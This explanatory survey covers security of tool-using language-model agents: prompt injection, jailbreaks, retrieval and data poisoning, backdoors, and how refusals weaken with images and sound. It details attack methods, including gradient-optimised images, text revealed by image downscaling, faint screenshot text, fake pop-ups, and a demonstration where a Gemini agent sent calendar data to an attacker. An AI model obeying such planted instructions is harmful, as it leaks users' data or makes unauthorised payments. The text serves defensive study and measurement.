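# Security of tool-using language-model agents: images, sound, sensors, tools and poisoned data

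## How a tool-using agent takes in data and acts on it

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads its context, produces a request to use a tool, receives the result and continues until the task is finished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, similarly gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. Browsing agents, coding agents and office assistants all fit this definition.

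Agents pose a different security problem from chatbots because they hold delegated authority. They choose actions and change stored data on behalf of a person or an organisation (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Secure LLM Agents*). When an agent fails, it may send money or leak a file, rather than just produce a bad paragraph as a chatbot would. Research on the subject is young. Of the 247 papers that Ling and colleagues survey, 3 date from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025 and 81 from the first four months of 2026.

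### One turn of the loop

Take as a running example an office assistant that handles expenses. It reads photographed receipts, accepts spoken requests, searches an archive of company policy, and can send email and payments. An employee photographs a taxi receipt and asks aloud for a refund. The following then happens:

1. The program that runs the assistant places a system message at the head of the context. The developer wrote this message. It describes the assistant's job and lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts.
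2. The program adds the user's task, which here consists of the spoken request and the photograph.
3. The model generates a tool call: a structured output that names a function and its arguments, in this case a search of the archive for rules on taxis. The model cannot search anything itself. The program parses the call and runs the search.
4. The program appends the result, perhaps two paragraphs of travel policy, and runs the model again on the whole sequence.
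5. The model generates a payment call with a payee and an amount, and after that an email to the employee. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer instead of a call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual version of this cycle as ReAct, a pattern that alternates reasoning, action and observation. It matters for security that the program feeds the accumulated context back to the model at every step. A sentence that arrived with the search result at step 4 is therefore still there when the model fills in the payee at step 5.

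### One sequence, divided only by markers

Before each run, the program converts the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A chat template inserts special markers to show where the system message ends, where the user's words begin and which part came from a tool. Hofer and colleagues stress that only these markers distinguish the parts. The architecture has no separate channel for instructions, and the same attention mechanism processes the developer's rules and text from a stranger's web page.

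In a vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into vectors that the model processes in the same sequence as text. Speech may pass through a similar encoder and join that sequence, or a recogniser may first transcribe it into plain text, which may not show who was speaking. Image encoders are also used in computer-use agents, which read screenshots and act by mouse and keyboard, and in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

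Developers train models to give the marked parts different authority: the system message takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how well this ranking holds inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles and trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then placed messages from real users inside tool markers. In all four models, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" at most 20%, even though the markers labelled the text as tool output.

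This confusion is correlated with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, keeping the malicious command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the classifier scored the command as least like user text to 70% when it scored the command as most like user text. Holding the command fixed makes a causal reading more plausible than a correlation alone would, though changing the surrounding text may also change how persuasive the command is in ways the classifier does not measure. The four probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

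A related experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests why good benchmark scores can mislead. On most of the models they tested, a plain command hidden in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2% of cases. When they added fake reasoning that imitated the model's own, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70%. They conclude that current models have memorised familiar attacks but not learned to track where text comes from.

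Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the early telephone network, which had the same weakness. The network carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switch by whistling.

Whether language models can be fixed in an equivalent way is disputed. David C doubts it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and programmers can prevent the attack by passing the field's contents to the database as data that it will not execute. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, since it only predicts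 the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party may always be able to persuade to misuse its privileges. He recommends designing systems to limit the damage. Ye and colleagues are more open to a fix. They treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open problem of model design and training, though none of the models they probed had one.

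### The channels of the office assistant

A channel is any route by which data reaches the model or its output takes effect. The office assistant has seven relevant channels. The checks in the last column draw partly on the Forum's brief and partly on *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026). A given office may not have all of these checks.

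| Channel | Who can write to it | Form at the model | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The developer | Text at the head of the sequence | Internal review; training that gives it priority |
| Typed request | The employee | Text under the user marker | Refusal training; classifiers for known attacks |
| Spoken request | The employee, or any voice or loudspeaker near the microphone | A transcript, or vectors from an audio encoder | Text filters, where a transcript exists |
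| Receipt photograph | Whoever printed, edited or sent the receipt | Vectors from an image encoder, sometimes with extracted text | File checks; text filters, where software extracts the words |
| Policy archive | Anyone with permission to add or edit documents | Passages inside a tool result | Access permissions; lists of approved sources |
| Tool descriptions and other tool results | The companies behind the email and payment tools | Text in the tool list or under the tool marker | Directories of vetted tools; sandbox tests |
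| Tool calls (outward) | The model, and so anyone whose text steers it | Structured output that the program executes | Argument checks; permissions; human approval |

The assistant also has all three properties of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum explains that combining the three makes an agent much more dangerous. An assistant that could read receipts but not send email or make payments would still be vulnerable to the same hidden instruction, though an attack could do far less damage.

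### Kinds of attack

Prompt injection is the placing of instructions in data that an agent reads, so that it does what the attacker wants instead of, or as well as, the user's task. The term dates from 2022, when injections were usually typed straight into a chatbot. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), in which the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly but plants text where the model will later retrieve it. They built a test assistant on GPT-4 with search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the malicious message to them. In another, the assistant saved part of an injection to its memory and was compromised again in a new session when the user asked it to consult its notes.

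These demonstrations used prepared content and did not measure how often such attacks succeed. Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it arrived through a web page, because the filter covered only what the user typed. Greshake and colleagues also put instructions inside an image, an early case of visual prompt injection, for which others have since measured success rates.

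A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it do what it was trained to refuse. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. The two categories overlap because a hidden instruction may also need to overcome the model's refusal.

Poisoning attacks start earlier. In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to a model's training data. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker adds chosen documents to a store that the agent searches while it works. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that "poisoning" alone is too loose a term, because the poisoned object may be a training set, a document store, a tool description or a memory, and each needs different defences. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present, which may be a string, an image, an object or a situation.

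The office assistant shows how the kinds differ in what the attacker controls and when. Suppose the aim is a fraudulent payment:

- With a jailbreak, a dishonest employee controls the request and acts during the conversation.
- With prompt injection, a supplier prints an instruction on a receipt, and it takes effect when someone photographs it.
- With retrieval poisoning, someone alters a page in the archive and waits for a matching search. The page need not contain any instruction, as a false spending limit would do.
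- With data poisoning, the attacker acts before the office has installed the assistant. If the result is a backdoor, the assistant behaves normally until a receipt with, say, a certain logo appears.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly sorts attacks by timing. Some take effect within one run of the model, within one session, or across sessions through stored memory. Others lie in the weights or have no distinct moment of attack. A filter that inspects each message as it arrives is poorly suited to catching a payload that entered weeks earlier.

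*A Trembling House of Cards* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early overview of attacks on agents. It divides an agent into perception, "brain" and action, and describes 12 attack scenarios, including instructions hidden in product images, a poisoned document store, a backdoored model and doctored tool documentation. The scenarios involve an imaginary agent, and the evidence for them comes mostly from earlier attacks on standalone language models. The paper is useful for its coverage, but it does not establish how likely any of the attacks is to work.

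### Attackers ranked by access

An attacker needs the least access to plant instructions in a web page the agent visits or a receipt it reads, because anyone can produce one. Greshake and colleagues noted that this kind of injection takes less skill and money than a backdoor and almost no knowledge of the model. However, the attacker has to wait for the agent to read the page or receipt, and usually has to guess what task it will be doing.

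An attacker who controls a tool the agent uses is in a stronger position. The tool's provider supplies both the description that enters the agent's context wherever the tool is installed and the results of every call. Many agents connect to third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool can run malicious code and inject prompts at the same time.

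An attacker who can write to a store the agent searches can plant a document that stays there and that the agent may retrieve for every user whose query matches it. In an office, planting one normally requires an insider, a stolen account or an automatic feed of outside documents.

Training data ranks highest because whatever the model learns from it is stored in the weights and so reaches every customer, and deleting the source afterwards does not remove it. The ranking reflects depth of access much more than difficulty. Much training text comes from the open web, so the owner of an ordinary website may have this level of access too, and researchers have begun to measure what it costs.

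Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. More knowledge does not always produce better attacks. On a small open model, Hofer and colleagues found that a black-box method, in which a second language model writes and revises injections, succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 24.1% for a gradient-based method. They attribute the gap to the gradient search being unstable under a reasonable computing budget. Injections tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack to get around it.

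### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal is reached, so it depends on how that goal is defined. For the office assistant, an experimenter could count a run as successful when the model mentions the fraudulent payment, when it generates the payment call, or when the money leaves the account, and the same runs would yield a different rate under each definition. Hofer and colleagues use a strict criterion and inspect the state of a simulated environment afterwards, for instance to see whether an email was sent.

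The number of tries matters as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method drew 392 responses per request and kept the best, while the second drew only one. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance of success per try becomes 98% over 392 tries, without any improvement in the attack.

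The judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded is usually another model, and its errors affect the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge counts as successes and FPR is the share of failures it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge mostly counts failures as successes when it errs on the first system and mostly misses real successes when it errs on the second.

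Even success rates from a single paper may not be comparable. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and 30% for success within four attempts. Four attempts that each succeed 5% of the time on average can give at most 20%, so the two figures cannot be based on the same count. Different benchmarks may also count success differently, so a high rate on an image benchmark and a low one on a text benchmark do not show that images are the weaker channel. Showing that would take an experiment that sends the same goals through both channels, with equal numbers of attempts and a judge whose errors are known for each.

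## Why refusals learned from text weaken with images and sound

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests mainly through written examples. Many models also accept images or sound, and they often answer requests presented as a picture or a recording that they would refuse as typed text. Several research groups have measured this gap and tried to explain it. Their experiments concern jailbreaks, so they provide only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

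### How an image or a sound reaches the language model

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, divide a typical vision-language model into three parts. The encoder produces a series of vectors, usually one for each small patch of the picture. A projector, often a small network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The third part is the language model itself, called the decoder:

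reply = decoder(projector(encoder(image)), text)

Audio models often follow the same plan. Where a recogniser transcribes the speech first, the causes discussed below mostly do not apply.

Each typed token maps to one of a fixed set of vectors, whereas an image vector can take values that match no word. The decoder may therefore represent a picture well enough to discuss it, but in a region of its vector space where it had little training in refusing. Refusals do seem to happen in the decoder, since the method Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) tested in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* could influence them there but not at the encoder or the projector.

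### How large the gap is

Researchers measure the gap by giving a model the same request in two forms. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 972 unsafe requests from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, each with a text-only version and a version that moves part of the content into an image.

| Model | Refused, text only (%) | Refused, with image (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
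| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the average refusal rate of the four open models fell by 31.61%. This figure is in percentage points, since it is the mean of the first four differences in the table. The average fell from 57.5% to 25.9%, so these models lost more than half of their refusals.

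Zhang and colleagues ran two checks on whether refusals might have fallen because the image versions were vaguer and the models no longer knew what the user wanted. First, they had two models judge whether the text and image versions of each unsafe request had the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini judged that they did in 97% of cases, and Gemini-3-Flash in 98%. Second, they had GPT-5.4-mini classify the answers that the open models gave instead of refusing. Between 83% and 98% of these answers addressed the original request at least in part, though LLaVA-NeXT fully addressed only 25% of the requests. These checks make it unlikely that the models missed the subject of the requests, but a model can understand what a request is about without recognizing it as harmful.

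The size of the fall is also less certain than reporting it to two decimal places implies. In a later experiment in the same paper, LLaVA without any defence refused about 196 of 772 unsafe image prompts (25.39%). These prompts appear to come from the original 972. LLaVA had refused only about 6 of those, so the two experiments must have differed in their prompts or their scoring.

In *VLM-Guard* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that adding a blank image to harmful instructions weakened the refusals of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, raising the attack success rate on 100 instructions from 15% to 34%. Newer models mostly lack this weakness. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 472 harmful intents, varying the typed query and the image separately. When the typed query was openly harmful, a blank image lowered refusal rates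 by at most 7.4 percentage points and raised Qwen3-VL-2B's by 10. Five of the models refused over 90% of these queries regardless of the image.

The results changed when Li and colleagues moved the harm out of the typed text and used a neutral query that asked for the steps of the activity in the image. The models refused between 10% and 93% of harmful pictures. When the image contained the harmful request as written words, they refused between 62% and 100%, and every model refused more often than it did with pictures. Some of that difference may be due to pictures that leave the intent unclear. Still, the experiment suggests that the presence of an image matters much less than whether the decoder receives the harmful part as language.

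### Too few unsafe images in training

The simplest explanation is that multimodal models have too few unsafe images and videos to learn refusals from. D'Incà and colleagues note that such data is harder to collect than unsafe text, so these models mostly inherit their refusals from the language model inside them.

More safety examples help, but unevenly. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. The attack success rate fell from 82.1% to 34.1% on images and from 56.6% to 37.4% on audio, but rose from 65.6% to 72.8% on video. Training on SPA-VL, another image-based set, raised the video rate to 88.6%. A developer who relied on examples alone would probably need them for every medium and for many combinations of media.

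The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because very few examples can be enough. After Zhang and colleagues applied standard fine-tuning with 200 examples to their four open models, the models refused an average of 67% of unsafe image prompts. With 200 image-text pairs and a method that targets the models' internal activations, the refusal rate was 99.8%. A model is unlikely to learn what is harmful from 200 pairs alone, so these models had probably already learned most of it from text.

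### Inputs that an attacker can optimise

Images also give an attacker a technical advantage, because the attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can only replace a word with another word. The encoder, projector and decoder are all differentiable, so a white-box attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the reply.

Let *x* be the image, *q* the text that accompanies it and *t* a reply the attacker wants, such as one that starts by agreeing to help. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

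minimise over δ: *L*(δ) = −log *p*(*t* | *x* + δ, *q*), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The bound limits the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, no value moves by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would rarely notice. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps that reduce *L* and cuts the result back to the bound after each one:

δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(∇*L*(δ)), −ε, ε)

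Here η is the step size. Another clip keeps every colour value within its valid range. Attackers can also use gradients to guide a search over text, but they have to swap whole tokens, and Hofer and colleagues found such a search unstable.

Two papers from 2023 applied this technique to language models that accept images: *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by Carlini and colleagues, and *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models* by Qi and colleagues. They showed that optimised images could make the open models of the time produce content they would otherwise refuse.

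A skilled attacker can weaken refusals further by optimising the input, but the gap described above appears even without optimisation. The images in MM-SafetyBench are ordinary illustrations and rendered text, and the blank image that weakened LLaVA had no optimised content.

### The refusal direction

Another explanation concerns the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from an input. Refused and accepted requests tend to lie apart along one direction in this space. To find it, researchers run the model on text prompts and record the activation *h* at the last token of each prompt. They then compute

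*r* = μ_refused − μ_accepted

*d* = *r* / ‖*r*‖

*s*(*h*) = *h* · *d*

where μ_refused is the mean activation for harmful prompts that the model refused and μ_accepted is the mean for harmless prompts that it answered. The score *s* is the projection of an activation onto the refusal direction *d*. A higher score goes with a stronger tendency to refuse.

D'Incà and colleagues use this definition, and Zhang and colleagues use a similar one. Guo and colleagues instead compare harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Their definition depends less on the difference between harmful and harmless subjects, so the three papers do not study exactly the same direction.

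A small example shows how an image could defeat a refusal. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but suppose there are two:

- The mean activation is (7, 9) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for accepted ones. The difference is (6, 8), with length 10, so *d* = (0.6, 0.8).
- The two means score 11.4 and 1.4. Suppose the model refuses anything above the midpoint, 6.4.
- An employee types a request for help with forging a receipt. Its activation is (6, 7), which scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2, and the model refuses.
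- The employee then photographs a note with the same request. Suppose the image shifts every activation by (−7, −1). The request now lies at (−1, 6) and scores −0.6 + 4.8 = 4.2, so the model answers.

The same shift would lower the score of a harmless request at (2, 1) from 2.0 to −3.0. The harmful request still scores 7.2 points higher than the harmless one, as it did in text. The model still separates the two, but the threshold is too high for images. Subtracting the shift, or lowering the threshold for images by 5 points, would restore the refusal.

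### Evidence that refusals survive but fail to trigger

A real model has no explicit refusal threshold, so Zhang and colleagues estimated one. They took 20 harmless inputs, pushed their activations along the refusal direction until the model refused, and used the median push needed as the threshold. They did this separately for text and for text with images.

They then applied a push of the estimated size to 50 harmless image inputs per model. Pushing along the text-derived refusal direction made the models refuse 68 to 92% of these inputs. An equal push in the opposite direction made them refuse at most 8%, and one at right angles at most 18%. The text-derived direction therefore still controls refusals when an image is present, and the effect does not come merely from disturbing the model.

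Unsafe requests often did not cross the threshold on their own, especially as images. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of unsafe text prompts crossed it, compared with 42.59% of their image versions. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the shares were 88.99% and 51.85%. For the two LLaVA models, they were about 32% for text and almost zero for images.

MMAligner, which Zhang and colleagues based on this finding, fine-tunes the model so that unsafe image inputs cross the threshold. One term in its training objective penalises inputs that fall short, another penalises inputs that go too far beyond, and others limit changes to the activations of harmless inputs. In a small test, the fine-tuned model refused fewer than 4% of harmless image inputs. On SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday situations not used in training, the average refusal rate rose from 23.75% to 75%, compared with 99.8% on the original benchmark.

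Zhang and colleagues also attacked the repaired models with images optimised to minimise the score along the refusal direction, using ε = 8/255. At most 5% of attempts on each model produced a coherent harmful answer. The search had only ten steps, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would withstand an attacker who runs thousands of steps or optimises for the harmful answer itself.

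### Sound, video and the drift away from text

Guo and colleagues extended the analysis to sound, using three open models that accept text, images, audio and video. Without defences, attacks in their benchmark succeeded 82 to 86% of the time with images, 66 to 74% with video and 21 to 58% with audio. Attacks that combined several media succeeded least often, at 13 to 43%, so adding media does not always weaken refusals. The audio results varied too much between models for a single general rate to be useful.

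To measure how far an input moves from its text equivalent, Guo and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations of matched multimodal and text-only requests. They then removed the part of this difference that lay along the refusal direction *r*:

*g* = *g*_raw − ((*g*_raw · *r*) / ‖*r*‖²) *r*

In the forged-receipt example, the shift of (−7, −1) consists of (−3, −4) along the refusal direction and the drift *g*, (−4, 3), at right angles to it. Drift does not directly change the refusal score. But as it increased, the harmful requests that a model refused and those that it answered increasingly overlapped along the refusal direction, and attack success rose. Guo and colleagues call this "safety geometry collapse". It is worse than the uniform shift in the example, because moving a threshold cannot separate groups that have merged.

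They tested whether drift causes the failures by subtracting a multiple of *g* from the activations, and attack success generally fell. Since *g* is at right angles to *r*, the subtraction could not have raised the refusal score directly. The later layers raised it, much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Subtracting too much damaged the models' general abilities, presumably because some of the drift carries information about the image or sound.

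The resulting defence, ReGap, makes a small trial correction and applies a stronger one if the refusal score responds. On the main benchmark, it reduced average attack success from 65.7% to 20.8% in the smallest model, from 64.1% to 27.8% in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and from 54.5% to 27.5% in the largest. It also helped all three models on a separate audio benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, however, attack success against MiniCPM-o-4.5 fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%. Guo and colleagues estimated the drift on a separate part of their main benchmark, and that estimate may not suit other inputs.

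### Text-derived refusals also work on images

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone can make a model safer with images. They asked three models to caption safe and unsafe pictures while amplifying each activation's component along the direction. At most layers, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction did generalise to images. However, the results depended heavily on the layer and on how strongly the component was amplified. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

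The cause was an offset, shared by all images, that shifted their raw activations towards refusal whether or not the picture was safe. Amplifying that shift made the model refuse almost everything. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the offset from randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. Subtracting it separated safe pictures from unsafe ones much better.

The MARS method combines this correction with rules for choosing the layer and the strength. On unsafe pictures, it raised refusals from 14.2% to 78.5% in Qwen3-VL and from 0.2% to 68.1% in Molmo2, while refusals of safe pictures rose to 2.2% and 7.3%. Without the offset correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures. On video, MARS raised refusals by Qwen3-VL from 28.8% to 88.2%, but refusals by InternVL 3.5 reached only 11.9%. MARS also lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 on MMMU, a test of general ability, from 50.8%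 to 38.2%.

This result may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that images move unsafe requests away from refusal, because the two studies measured different things. D'Incà and colleagues measured raw activations, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured each input against the average harmless image input and a threshold estimated for images. Suppose that in the receipt example an image added 3 points to every score but raised the threshold from 6.4 to 14. The harmful request would score 12.2, higher than in text, but the model would still answer it because 12.2 is below 14. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same models and layers.

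The work on drift and on MARS implies that multimodal training usually leaves the refusal mechanism in place but badly calibrated for non-text inputs. Developers may therefore be able to recover many refusals without collecting large sets of unsafe images. However, they cannot assume that a model that refuses reliably in text will do so with other kinds of input, or that one correction will suit every model and medium.

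Recalibration can probably recover only some refusals. Li and colleagues found that about 5 directions capture the difference between safe and unsafe text, while pictures need at least 50. Zhang and colleagues exclude harms that exist only in the image, because recalibration can't reactivate a refusal the model never learned. MARS's success on unsafe pictures suggests that the text direction also captures some visual harm, but many unsafe pictures still got through.

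### Refusing a user and ignoring a document

In all these experiments the request itself is harmful, and the model should refuse it no matter who makes it. In a prompt injection, the request may be harmless in itself. For example, a receipt might include an instruction for the office assistant to pay a certain account, and a manager might type the same sentence for good reason. A refusal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has little to detect there. The assistant needs to recognise that the sentence came from a receipt and therefore carries no authority, but Ye and colleagues found that models track such origins poorly even in text.

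Zhang and colleagues also assume an attacker who can control both the image and the text around it, whereas someone who plants an instruction on a receipt controls only the image, and that instruction competes with the employee's real task. The fall of 31.61 points therefore cannot be used to estimate how much better injections work through images. These benchmarks also score only written replies, so they do not show whether an agent that refuses in words would also withhold the tool call. A repair like MMAligner could bring refusals of harmful requests close to 100% without making the assistant any less likely to pay the wrong account.

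## Instructions hidden in images and screenshots

Attackers can put an instruction into a picture or onto a screen in several ways, which differ in what a person would notice and in what the attacker has to control or know.

| Kind of injection | What a person sees | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | The instruction, if they look closely | A place to post text or a picture |
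| Faint text | An ordinary page or picture | The same, and a model that reads very low contrast |
| Text revealed by downscaling | An ordinary picture at full size | Knowledge of how the software resizes images |
| Fake interface elements | A pop-up or button that may look out of place | Control over part of the page |
| Optimised pixel patterns | An ordinary or slightly noisy picture | Usually the weights of the model under attack |

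### Readable text

An agent that works from screenshots receives an app's own buttons and a stranger's comment in the same image, without any code to show who wrote what. An attacker therefore only needs to put instructions in a review, a message or a product photo that the agent will look at.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured how well this works on phones. They took 96 screenshots from ten apps and made 1,111 altered versions, using an image-editing model to draw luring text where the apps display comments, reviews and messages. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and several open models, chose the attacker's intended action on 23.0 to 30.2% of the altered screenshots. The average success rate was 43% for Amazon screenshots and 20% for TikTok ones. Attack success had almost no correlation with how realistic the screenshot looked (−0.03), so a filter that searches for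 unnatural-looking text would be a poor defence.

Each of these results is a single predicted action on a single screenshot. The researchers also wrote the user goals so that at least one area where users can post content was a plausible place to tap. Some of the wrong taps may have been ordinary mistakes.

Pictures can convey an instruction without words. NVIDIA describes injections made of emoji-like sequences and rebus puzzles, which a filter for written commands is unlikely to recognise.

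### Text too faint for people

People overlook pale text on a pale background, but an image encoder receives the exact colour values. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack that used such text against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

DeepKeep, a security vendor, makes broader claims for a technique it calls InkJect. According to IT-Online, the attacker puts white-on-white text into an image in a public code repository and waits for a developer to point a model at it. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep also claims that skewing the text defeated scanners that extract words from images, while the models could still read it. It says GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are susceptible, but IT-Online's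 report gives no success rates, so the claims show at most that the attack can work.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by putting a line of injected text on a strip at the top of a document and changing the strip's background from black to nearly the colour of the page. The attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Faint text is therefore a much more serious problem for some models than for others, although an attacker who tuned the wording for low contrast might succeed more often.

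### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

Many programs shrink large images before passing them to a model. An attacker can prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows an instruction once it is shrunk.

The simplest resizing method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. If the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, only one pixel in 16 affects the result. An attacker who changes those pixels can make the small image show anything while leaving about 94% of the large one untouched.

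Other methods take a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. If *x* is the full-size image, *W* the table of weights and *t* the small picture the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

minimise over δ: ‖*W*(*x* + δ) − *t*‖²

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a version of the attack for bicubic resizing, which computes each new pixel from 16 old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. The security company's tool brightens the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture. Shrinking the picture turns the dark background red but leaves the letters black, so the hidden text becomes legible.

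The attacker needs no access to the model but has to know which resizing algorithm and software library the system uses, because libraries implement the same algorithm differently. Trail of Bits identified both by submitting test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions.

In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Text that emerged from the picture made the agent send the user's calendar data to an attacker through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The user saw no request for confirmation because the default configuration for the Zapier tool server approved every tool call automatically. Similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and other products. Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

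This channel is easier to close than the others. A developer can limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or show the user the same image that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio, one of the products attacked, displayed the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one.

### Fake interface elements

A pop-up attack draws a dialog box or button on the page, and the agent clicks it as it would a real one. The attacker must control part of the page but doesn't need to know anything about the model. A person watching would probably notice the pop-up. The harm is also narrower than with a general instruction, since the attack usually results in one click on an element the attacker chose.

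*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the phone study of the same name, tested an existing pop-up attack on SeeAct, a web agent that works in two steps. SeeAct first describes its next action and then matches the description to an element on the page. With four open models, the pop-ups changed the description in 15.3 to 29.4% of tasks but changed both steps in only 3.7 to 9.8%. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices, chooses its action in one step, and the same attack succeeded against it 25.2% of the time.

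### Optimised pixel patterns

Attackers can also use gradient-optimised images, like those in the jailbreaks of 2023, for prompt injection. These images need not contain any text. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* describes altered images that have no visible effect until the user types a particular kind of prompt.

Dai and colleagues restricted the attacker to an advertising slot of about 300 by 300 pixels on an otherwise trustworthy page. Their method generates an ordinary-looking picture and makes small changes to its darkest pixels. On 163 tasks, the attack changed the first of SeeAct's two steps, the description of its next action, 95.0 to 98.3% of the time, and changed both steps 70.2 to 97.2% of the time. It succeeded against OpenClaw 98.5% of the time.

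They explain these rates by the way attention works. A model divides a screenshot into patches, gives each patch a score *s* and converts the scores to weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights always add up to 1, so a patch can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a page has 1,000 ordinary patches that score 0 and an advertisement has 50 patches that score 5. The advertisement makes up less than 5% of the page but receives 50 × 148 / (1,000 + 50 × 148), or about 88%, of the attention. Dai and colleagues report that their optimisation shifted attention towards the altered area.

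The attack takes about an hour of computing per image and requires the target model's weights. Dai and colleagues list closed models as a limitation, so the success rates matter most for people who run agents on open models.

### An early evaluation of web agents

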